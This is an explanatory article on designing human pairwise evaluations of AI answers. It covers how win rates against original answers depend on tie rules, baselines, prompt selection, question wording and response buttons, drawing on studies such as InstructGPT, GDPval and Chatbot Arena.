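# Human pairwise evaluation of AI answers: measuring win rates against original answers, and what judges reward

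## What a win rate against original answers measures

Human pairwise evaluation tests whether a change to an AI system has improved its answers. A person compares the system's answers to the same prompt from before and after the change and picks the better one. For example, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) prints two answers from a collection of chatbot answers to the prompt "What do people mean when they talk about the 'nuclear family'?" One opens with "Oh that's a broad topic!" and describes the family most people grew up in, with a mother, a father and children. The other formally defines the term as a married couple and their dependent children, and adds that it derives from the central part of the atom. A person who read both chose the formal one. If a system had given the chatty answer before some further training and the formal one after it, this choice would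 count as one vote for the change.

In that case the chatty answer is the original answer, which the system gave before the change being tested, and the formal answer is the new answer. The judge is the person who chooses between them. A judge with no preference may declare a tie if the evaluator allows it. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new answer wins, and it means little unless readers know how ties were counted. For example, *Self-Refine* (2023) tests a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. The researchers acted as judges, without knowing which output was which. On the task of inventing acronyms, they chose the rewritten output in 45% of cases and the direct one in 12%, and accepted either in the remaining 43%. The win rate is 45% if ties count as losses, 66% if they count as half a win, and 79% if they are excluded.

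A baseline is whatever the new answers compete against, which can be the original answers, a fixed reference model's answers or text that people wrote. *AutoRef* (2026) changed only the procedure for using an image generator, and four judges compared the resulting images with others. The images won 70% of comparisons against the same generator without the new procedure, and 64%, 63% and 46% against three other generators. Only the 70% is a win rate against original answers, so only that figure isolates the effect of the new procedure.

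### Why evaluators ask for a choice

An evaluator could instead ask judges to mark each answer out of ten. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments comparing the two methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the 100 participants in each experiment either to give numbers (the area of a circle, a person's age in a photograph, the quality of an advertising tagline) or to pick the larger or better of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons to measure both groups' errors in the same way.

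Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, but the reduction in errors varied widely. For distances between cities, the error was 17% with comparisons and 46% with numbers. For taglines it was 29% against 31%, though taglines have no correct score, so "error" there means disagreement among participants. Judging chatbot answers is more like rating taglines than estimating distances, so an evaluator can probably expect a modest gain in consistency and a clearer gain in speed (251 seconds against 342 for the taglines). The results are also evidence against the idea that people compare items by silently scoring each one and checking which score is higher, because asking for the scores would then lose nothing.

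Another weakness of scores is that they depend on a standard the judge remembers, which can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions had stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors could pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers were bad. The mean share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair of unchanged models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. If people scored the original answers last year and the new answers today, they would mark the new ones more harshly. Comparing both answers today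 avoids this problem because judges apply the same standard to both.

The price is information. A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice between two answers can take two.

### Where the measure comes from

Two OpenAI studies used the win rate as their main measure of language models, though neither used original answers as its main baseline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had judges compare each model's summary of a Reddit post with the summary written by the person who posted it. Judges preferred the summaries of a model trained on human choices 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. Each model was compared with the posters' summaries, not with the other model, so 61% is not the rate at which judges would prefer the smaller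 model's summaries to the larger one's.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Their baseline was an intermediate model trained on answers that people had written for the purpose. They chose it because its performance was near the middle of the systems they studied, which left room for both higher and lower scores. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against this baseline, while two models trained on public collections of language tasks won 29.8% and 26.8%. When judges compared InstructGPT directly with GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples to show it what to do. InstructGPT was the same in both comparisons, so the 14-point difference reflects the change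 to GPT-3's prompt.

Both studies used people's choices to build the models as well as to test them. This is preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had earlier applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They chose comparisons over scores partly because people found them easier "in some domains". After preference training, the judges who measure a win rate may share the tastes that the model was trained to satisfy. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated their evaluation with judges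 who had supplied no training data, and those judges preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Public arenas moved pairwise comparison from the laboratory to open websites. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, which opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes, and only then learns the models' names. The organisers asked visitors to choose between answers rather than score them because they saw no way to get a large, changing public to use the same scale. They rank the systems from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system a strength and uses those strengths to calculate the chance that one system beats another. The site had gathered more than 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Other groups have since used the format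 for code completion, scientific questions and, in *DSArena* (2026), complete data-science reports. An arena ranks many systems on whatever its visitors ask, but it measures the effect of a change to one system only if the versions before and after the change both take part.

A model judge is an AI system that compares answers in a person's place. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) presents such judges as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would be very expensive to collect. The approximation most needs checking when developers have used an automatic judge to guide the change being evaluated. *AutoRef* was such a case, and the researchers used human judges to check whether the gains held up.

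### How often, and by how much

A win rate measures how often judges prefer the new answer, but not how much better it is. For example, if judges compare answers to 100 prompts and notice every difference, three changes to the system might produce the following results, scored on a scale where one point is a barely noticeable improvement.

| Change | Wins, ties, losses | Win rate (tie = half a win) | Average gain per answer |
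|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer 1 point better | 100, 0, 0 | 100% | +1 point |
| 10 answers 50 points better, 90 the same | 10, 90, 0 | 55% | +5 points |
| 95 answers 1 point better, 5 answers 50 points worse | 95, 0, 5 | 95% | −1.55 points |

By win rate, the second change looks almost worthless, although it does five times as much good as the first. The third looks very successful even though it does more harm than good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) make the same point in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* about systems that occasionally fail catastrophically. People may reasonably prefer the rival even when such a system wins more than half of the individual comparisons.

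Whitfill and Slocum prove that collecting more votes does not solve this problem. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. One developer cares mostly about the first prompt, and another cares mostly about the second. Both developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they make identical choices. Any procedure that uses only those choices must therefore recommend the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

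A more lopsided vote does not necessarily mean a larger improvement, although the Bradley–Terry model converts a larger majority into a larger difference in strength. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so both votes come out near 100% even though the second improvement is much larger. Most collections of choices also have only one vote for each pair of answers, so there is no majority to measure.

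To address this, they asked five judges how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. No money changed hands. The formal answer about the nuclear family was worth 0.13 on the study's scale. For a question about common data structures, where one answer was a proper list and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", the better answer was worth 6.34. A win rate counts each of these as one win. The judges reported that the extra question lengthened their work by 6 to 10%. That extra time is worthwhile if the stated amounts are reliable, but what people say they would pay is an imperfect guide to what they would actually pay.

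Ratings are the more familiar way to measure how much better one answer is than another. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), 100 participants rated original answers to 50 queries alongside two revised versions of each. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the revisions averaged 7.33 and 7.29. The revisions were reliably better, but by less than half a point, which a win rate would not have shown. Average ratings have problems too. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that one judge may use only the bottom of a scale and another only the top, and that judges may not treat the steps between marks as equal. They prefer to show people several outputs from both systems, then ask them to estimate how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. In their test on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes, this method recovered all five of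 the preferences they expected, while average ratings recovered two.

The win rate also doesn't measure whether either answer is good. A judge who must pick a winner will pick one even when both answers are bad. Chatbot Arena let visitors vote "both are bad" instead, and about one vote in six in the sample that Chen and colleagues studied went to that option. A winning answer can also be false. The judge chose the formal answer about the nuclear family even though it is wrong about the origin of the phrase, which comes from "nucleus" in its general sense of a core and has nothing to do with atoms. Whitfill and Slocum describe both answers as accurate. Such errors are easy to overlook. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that factual errors lowered people's overall scores far less than refusals to answer did. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness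 separately from preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

### The decisions an evaluator has to make

The baseline and the prompts determine what a win rate measures. To measure the effect of a change, the evaluator needs original answers from the same system without that change. The evaluator also has to decide how much help the baseline gets, since adding a few examples to its prompt lowered InstructGPT's win rate by 14 points. If the change matters mainly for a small class of prompts, such as medical questions, a sample of everyday requests will give a win rate near 50% however large the improvement, so that class may need its own comparison.

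The evaluator then writes the question, decides whether judges may call a tie or reject both answers, and arranges the display so that nobody can tell which answer is new. The next step is to decide who the judges will be, how many will see each pair, and whether any of them may have helped train the system. The evaluator should settle the tie rule and the number of comparisons before voting starts, because results like *Self-Refine*'s on acronyms can be accurately reported in three different ways. Finally, the evaluator chooses what to measure alongside the win rate. Length and formatting matter because they can win votes on their own. Measuring how strongly judges prefer an answer requires asking them one more question, and measuring accuracy requires someone to check the facts.

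## Choosing the original answers and the prompts

Before judging begins, the evaluator has to choose the prompts and a baseline to compare the new answers against. There are four common kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|
| The same system's answers without the change | Whether the change improved the answers |
| An earlier draft of the same answer | Whether revising the draft improved it |
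| A fixed reference model's answers | How the system compares with others, or progresses over time |
| Human-written work | Whether the system can match a person at the task |

### Rewritten captions and translations

When the change is an extra editing step, the earlier draft is the natural baseline. In *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time*, Berger, Abend and colleagues (2025) paid people to correct machine-written photo captions with as few changes as possible, then trained a model to imitate the corrections. For each of four captioning models, they took 50 photographs and showed three judges the original and rewritten captions, unlabelled and in random order. A caption won if at least two judges preferred it. The rewritten captions won 76% of comparisons on overall quality, with ties counted as losses.

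The judges also answered four narrower questions, and the largest gain was in how much of the picture the caption covered. For example, the edit to "There is a bench on the side of the road" added that the bench was "next to a body of water". The two versions share most of their words, so the difference comes from the edit rather than from chance variation between two generated captions. But the 76% applies to weak originals, which an editing step can beat easily because there is a lot to fix. The researchers left BLIP, a stronger captioning model, out of this test because they expected less improvement there. In automatic scoring, rewriting BLIP's captions slightly lowered two of the four main scores and slightly raised the other two.

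Ki and Carpuat (2025), in *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, changed the input instead. They had a model simplify English sentences before a translation model translated them. The original answer was the same translation model's translation of the unsimplified sentence. Three bilingual judges compared 20 pairs of translations in each of three languages. They preferred the translations of simplified sentences in German and Chinese. In Russian, they found the original translations more fluent and closer to the intended meaning, although an automatic quality score had risen in all three languages.

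The judges may have noticed something in Russian that the automatic score missed. But 20 pairs are too few to be sure of any of the three results, and agreement was lowest in Russian, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Human-written work and GDPval

Human-written baselines vary depending on who writes them. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used answers that people had posted on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit as the baseline. They removed over-explained passages from AI answers, and the edited answers won 67.4% of comparisons with the posts, even though judges more often identified the posts as human-written. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the editing, because the unedited AI answers might have beaten the posts too.

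OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard by using the work of professionals. It collects 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, chose the mainly computer-based occupations that earn the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's finished work. One task, shown on the researchers' 2026 conference poster of the same name, asks a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii to write an illustrated guide to managing reservations. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

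The researchers used 220 of the tasks for grading. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers generated three answers per task from each model and had three experts grade each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model would take one person about a working year.

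Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting cases where only one of them called a tie as half an agreement. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time, so even experienced professionals often disagree about which work is better. The researchers also showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to the human's. In 23% of the new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. Most commonly, experts rated it usable but weaker than the human's, and in about 29% of ratings they judged it bad or catastrophic.

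Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have gone well past that:

- Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a rate of 70.9% that appears to belong to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.
- The researchers' 2026 poster puts the top model at roughly 74%, counting ties with wins.
- The news site Argus Report gives 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, though this is a second-hand figure with no tie rule attached.

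The tie rule matters here because the public GDPval leaderboard has separate figures for wins alone and for wins plus ties, as the research group Epoch AI explains. More recent figures are harder to find. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

A high score on GDPval does not mean a model can do the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Part of the reason may be that GDPval prompts are unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving the model to work out where to find data and how to approach the task.

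### How the baseline changes the number

Suppose new answers beat the originals 60% of the time, and the originals beat a weak reference model 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying the odds for these two comparisons gives the odds that the new answers beat the reference. The odds are 1.5 and 9, so the new answers should have odds of 13.5 against the reference, which is a win rate of 13.5 / 14.5, or 93%. The improvement is 10 points above an even split in a direct comparison, but it raises the win rate against the weak reference by only 3 points.

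The table applies the same improvement to references of different strengths.

| Originals' win rate against the reference | New answers' win rate against it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 75% | 82% | 7 points |
| 90% | 93% | 3 points |

If the reference answers are much stronger or much weaker than the system's, most of an improvement won't show up in the win rate. If the system wins about half the time, the points it gains against the reference are almost the same as the points above 50% that the improved version would score against the old one. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt telling it to check its files for errors, and its win rate against professionals rose by 5 points. If it started at 40%, that corresponds to a win rate of about 55% over GPT-5's answers without the extra instructions.

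The same arithmetic underlies Elo ratings, which come from chess and are common in rankings of AI models. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, give the formula. If systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected win rate of A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and any other gap in ratings can also be converted into an expected win rate. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in third place, at 1856 on a version of GDPval. That 10-point lead gives Claude Opus 5.5 an expected win rate of 51.4% against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

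All of this assumes that each system has a single strength that doesn't depend on the judge or the prompt. Suppose instead that a third of judges care most about accuracy, a third about brevity and a third about warmth, and that they rank three answers as follows.

| Judge's priority | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | New | Original | Reference |
| Brevity | Original | Reference | New |
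| Warmth | Reference | New | Original |

Two thirds of the judges prefer the new answer to the original, and two thirds prefer the original to the reference. Each result gives odds of 2, so multiplying them gives predicted odds of 4, or an 80% win rate, for the new answer against the reference. But it wins only 33% of comparisons. Preferences that run in a circle like this are called intransitive. Each judge is consistent, and the circle appears only when the evaluator adds up their votes. Real systems also have different strengths. In GDPval, experts particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly.

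The prediction can also fail when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose the original answers beat the reference 90% of the time. If a change improves only those winning answers, the new answers could win 60% of comparisons against the originals and still beat the reference 90% of the time. If the change improves only the 10% that lost, the new answers could beat the reference every time, yet win only 55% against the originals, with ties counted as half a win. An evaluator who wants to know whether new answers beat the originals should therefore compare the two directly.

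### Choosing prompts, and how unchanged answers dilute the result

A random sample of real requests is the obvious choice for predicting what users will notice, but other purposes need other prompts. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval was wrong to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out industries such as government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. That makes sense for tracking what the most expensive models can do, but it would be a poor way to estimate how AI performs across office work in general, which is closer to what GDPval attempts. The mix of tasks also affects win rates within GDPval, because models won more often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours than on longer ones.

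Many changes affect only some answers. A new instruction about medical questions, for instance, may do nothing to a request for a poem. If a change alters 20% of answers and wins 75% of the comparisons on those, the other 80% are ties. With ties counted as half a win, the overall win rate is

50% + 20% × (75% − 50%) = 55%.

Despite this dilution, the 55% fairly describes the effect on all users, while the developer can use the 75% to judge how well the change works where it applies. An evaluator can report both, along with the share of answers that changed. A reader who has only the overall figure and that share can recover the other figure by dividing the 5 points above 50% by 0.2, then adding the resulting 25 points to 50%.

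Even when most answers are altered, the unaltered ones can still affect the overall win rate. One version of Ki and Carpuat's method chose whether to use the simplified sentence based on an automatic score, and used it for 1,197 of the 1,557 English sentences to be translated into German, or 77%. A 60% win rate on those would become 58% overall if the unchanged sentences counted as ties. Berger and colleagues found that even people hired to correct captions left 16.6% of them unchanged.

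Evaluators can save judges' time by showing them only the pairs of answers that differ. This works if the evaluator fixes the rule for "differ" in advance and a program applies it, for example by recording whether the medical instruction was triggered. Comparing the texts is often not enough, because a model that chooses its words partly at random will produce two different answers even when the change has had no effect.

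Boubdir and colleagues looked for the prompts on which two models differ most. They compared the probabilities that each model had assigned to the words of its own answer, ranked the prompts by the size of the difference, and sent the most different pairs to judges first. In the top fifth of the ranking, judges declared up to 54% fewer ties than in a random sample. The models were small and dated from 2022 and 2023, so the size of the reduction in ties may not be the same for larger or newer models.

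This is an efficient way to find out which of two models is better when one is better on almost all prompts. But the resulting win rate applies to the selected prompts and will usually be further from 50% than the rate on everyday requests. The worse model can even come out ahead, if it wins the few prompts with large differences but loses the many with small ones.

### Generating both answers fairly

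A test of one change should keep everything else the same: the prompt, any hidden instructions, the tools, the randomness setting and the maximum length. A length limit that suits the original answers may cut the new ones off mid-sentence, and judges will then mark them down because of the limit, not the change. Comparisons between different companies' models rarely meet this standard. GDPval ran Claude through its ordinary user interface so it could use its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. Those choices are sensible for comparing products, but they mean the result can't be credited to the models alone.

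Stored original answers don't have to be generated again, and they are what users actually received, but things other than the prompt may have changed since. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the user had seemed dissatisfied. They had a model rewrite the prompt behind the disappointing answer, and a model then answered the rewritten prompt. GPT-4o judged this new answer against the stored one.

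When the small model Llama 3 8B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new answers won 36% of comparisons, with ties counted as losses. When Llama 3 8B rewrote the prompts and GPT-4o answered them, the new answers won 59%. The rewriter was the same in both cases, so the 23-point difference comes from the model that answered. Isolating the effect of rewriting would require new GPT-4o answers to both the original and the rewritten prompts.

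Choosing prompts because the stored answer was bad can also inflate the win rate. Suppose a system gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, at random. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts with bad stored answers and reruns the unchanged system, half of the new answers will be good and win, and the other half will be bad and tie. With ties counted as half a win, the system has a 75% win rate over itself. Sarkar and colleagues' results probably include some of this effect, since the disappointing answers were partly bad luck. Generating new original answers removes it, because both sides then have the same chance of a good answer.

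Fresh answers also vary by chance, so Patwardhan and colleagues generated three per task. With one answer on each side, a side may win only because its answer happened to be unusually good. Generating several answers per prompt shows how much the verdict depends on chance. Comparing two sets of original answers with each other is a useful check. The win rate should be close to 50%, counting ties as half a win, and fewer ties mean that judges more often see a difference when nothing has changed.

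Both sides also need the same number of attempts. If an evaluator generates four answers, keeps the best and compares it with a single answer from the same system, the chosen answer will win 80% of the time, assuming that the judge has the same taste as whoever chose it and never declares a tie. This is because each of the five answers is equally likely to be the best, and four of them are on the same side. Picking the best of several answers can be a legitimate change to test, but the evaluator should then describe it as the change.

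### Showing that quality has not fallen

Some changes are meant to leave the quality of answers unchanged. A watermark, for example, is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text its model wrote. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and drawing one at random. SynthID-Text draws several candidates and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which pseudorandom scores calculated from a secret key and the preceding words decide each match. Averaged over all the possible scores, each candidate wins as often as the model would have picked it without the watermark, so the quality should stay the same. Someone with the key can check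 whether a text contains suspiciously many high-scoring words.

To test this on real users, the researchers sent a random fraction of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without a watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. The test was realistic, but each user saw only one answer, and the rates cover only users who chose to leave a rating. To provide a test that others could reproduce, the researchers also had people compare a smaller model's watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side. There was no significant difference in overall quality, correctness, helpfulness, relevance or grammar.

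If a small study finds "no significant difference", that is weak evidence that the new answers are as good as the originals, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. If 100 comparisons split evenly, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the votes) runs from about 40% to 60%, so the new answers could have a true win rate of only 40%.

A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The evaluator first sets the lowest acceptable win rate, such as 48% with ties counted as half a win. The change passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that figure. An even split over 3,000 comparisons without ties gives an interval from 48.2% to 51.8%, so the change would pass with a margin of two points below 50% but fail with a margin of one. The right margin depends on how valuable the change is, since a company might accept a slightly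 lower win rate for a reliable watermark but not for a new font.

Even a well-designed test of this kind can miss a loss. SynthID-Text, as configured for these experiments, makes repeated answers to the same prompt somewhat less varied, and judges who see only one answer from each side cannot notice that. A more general danger is that unaltered answers can hide a loss in the altered ones. If a change alters 5% of answers and wins only 30% of the comparisons on those, the overall win rate is still 49%, and a large enough study with a two-point margin would pass the change. The evaluator should therefore apply the margin to the altered answers separately.

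## Wording the question and showing the pair

On a typical judging screen, a person sees a prompt, two answers, a question and a row of buttons. What a win means depends on the question. When Zhang and colleagues compared AI answers with forum posts, they asked judges which answer they would "like or endorse". In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) simulated the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask lawyers, and had law students and graduate researchers choose the more realistic of two questions. The win rates in the first study therefore measure appeal, while those in the second measure realism.

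An evaluator can ask judges one overall question, such as "Which answer is better?", or separate questions about criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

### An overall choice or separate criteria

Criterion questions help explain a result. If the new answers win on clarity but lose on accuracy, the developer knows to work on accuracy. Combining those results into a single verdict is harder. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that averaging the criteria weights them equally, and that the criteria may depend on one another. They recommend also asking judges which answer they prefer overall, so that the judges weigh the criteria themselves.

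Criterion questions are also prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences each rating. A judge who enjoys a well-written answer may mark it as accurate without checking the facts. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reduced a detailed set of criteria to simpler impressions, and tended to reward dense answers with many references even when the references weren't credible or relevant.

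The halo effect is hard to measure because good answers are often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) warns that correlated scores alone are not evidence of a halo. After a statistical adjustment for this, trained essay markers showed almost no halo on one set of essays and a moderate one on another. The estimates rose sharply when the researchers calibrated the markers' scores together with those of AI models. A more direct check is to change one fact in an answer and see whether its clarity rating falls too. Hosking and colleagues tried something similar by pairing answers with prompts they weren't written for.

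The order of the questions also matters. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) asks judges whether the two final answers are equivalent, which has more complete support, and whether the citations add anything of substance before it asks them to choose A, B or a tie. This probably makes them more careful than ordinary users, who don't have a checklist. If the win rate is meant to predict what users will prefer, the choice between A, B and a tie should come first.

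*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared overall choices with detailed scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, under instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either chose the better output in each pair or scored each output against a checklist written by legal experts. The 51 lawyers' choices favoured the output meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Their checklist scores did so 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. A choice typically took 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7.

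But the better outputs were usually longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which output in each pair was longer, then had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in picking the better output was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal work takes more words, but the lawyers may have been fast partly because they picked the longer document.

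In the experiment, lawyers using the checklist scored outputs one at a time, while those making choices compared two. The poor result for checklists could therefore come from the criteria, the lack of a direct comparison, or both.

### One answer at a time or side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated these two factors. Professional translators evaluated news translations in three ways. They marked and classified errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two side by side, or compared two without marking errors. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

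The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when judges agree perfectly. In the error-marking methods, a tie means both translations received the same error score.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
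| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement was low under every method. It rose most when translators saw both versions and also marked the errors, perhaps because they treated shared errors more consistently. In the Chinese-to-English translations, when an error appeared in both versions, they marked it consistently 27% of the time when working on one version at a time and 68% of the time when they saw both. Marking a shared error in only one version creates a false difference between the two, which may also explain why ties were rarest when translators marked each version separately.

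A simple choice barely improved agreement, but it was much cheaper and ranked the systems almost identically. It found a statistically significant difference, at the 5% level, in eight of the ten pairs of systems, against six for each error-marking method. The translators did the one-at-a-time marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so practice could account for part of the gain.

These results support comparing new answers with the originals through a side-by-side choice on every pair, and marking errors in detail on a smaller sample to explain the outcome.

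### Why average ratings can point the wrong way

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky raise a stronger objection to rating answers separately, which is that the average can reverse a judge's true preference. Suppose a judge values answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but must give whole stars, and always rounds up. Every answer from system X is worth 3.9 to this judge. Half of system Y's answers are worth 3.1 and half 4.1.

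| System | Average value to the judge | Stars given | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.9 | always 4 | 4.0 |
| Y | 3.6 | half 4, half 5 | 4.5 |

The judge gets more from X, but Y has the higher rating. Rounding can reverse the order only when two systems are close, as they often are when an evaluator tests a small improvement. A finer scale, such as 0 to 100, greatly reduces this problem, but judges may still use different parts of the scale. For that, the researchers suggest showing every judge the same examples of the best and worst possible answers, which is feasible for translation but not for stories, where good answers can differ in endless ways.

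Their alternative is to ask people how likely it is that one system is better than the other. They recommend showing at least four outputs from each system, because people who had seen only one were overconfident. They also suggest asking the question in both directions and excluding anyone whose two estimates add up to more than 110%. The estimates measure how sure people are that one system is better but, like a win rate, don't measure how much better it is.

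### Which buttons to offer

| Buttons | What the evaluator learns | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A preference on every pair, however slight | Whether the judge saw any difference |
| A, B or tie | Which pairs seemed equal | Slight preferences that judges record as ties |
| Five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" | How strong each preference is | Comparability, since judges may define "much" differently |
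| A, B, tie or both bad | Whether either answer was acceptable | Which of two bad answers was less bad |

A forced choice can detect small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), judges consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5% of the pairs that had received the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. But judges who see no difference must still pick one, and their guesses look the same as real preferences in the data. Ties are common when judges can choose them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), judges called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons.

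A tie doesn't necessarily mean two systems are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of arena votes with roughly 30 to 40% ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, such as questions with one right answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often ties occurred. However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that model pairs with closer results had clearly higher tie rates.

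The two findings are probably compatible. Tang and colleagues looked at single votes, where the prompt matters a lot. The other study averaged at least 200 decisive votes for each pair of models, which evens out differences between prompts. A single tie may therefore reflect the prompt more than the systems, while a high tie rate over many prompts is better evidence that the systems are close.

A "both bad" button lets judges report that both answers failed, which a tie doesn't show. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in Indian languages, people picked a winner in only 53% of the comparisons where both answers contained made-up information. The button also reduces the number of votes that pick a winner. Chen and colleagues found that arena visitors rejected more answers over time, and that these extra rejections replaced votes for a winner while the share of ties stayed the same.

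A change in the share of "both bad" votes can move a win rate even when neither system has changed. Among pairs of models that Chen and colleagues could follow from 2023 to 2024, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If the new answers win 70% of the votes that pick a winner, there are no ties, and "both bad" counts as half a win, that rise alone would lower the win rate from 66.9% to 65.3%.

The rule for combining judges' votes also affects the results. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues counted a pair as bad if any judge marked it bad. With three judges who each independently reject 10% of pairs, this rule rejects 27%. It is cleaner to ask judges which answer they prefer, allowing ties, and then ask separately whether each answer is good enough to use.

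### Hiding which answer is new

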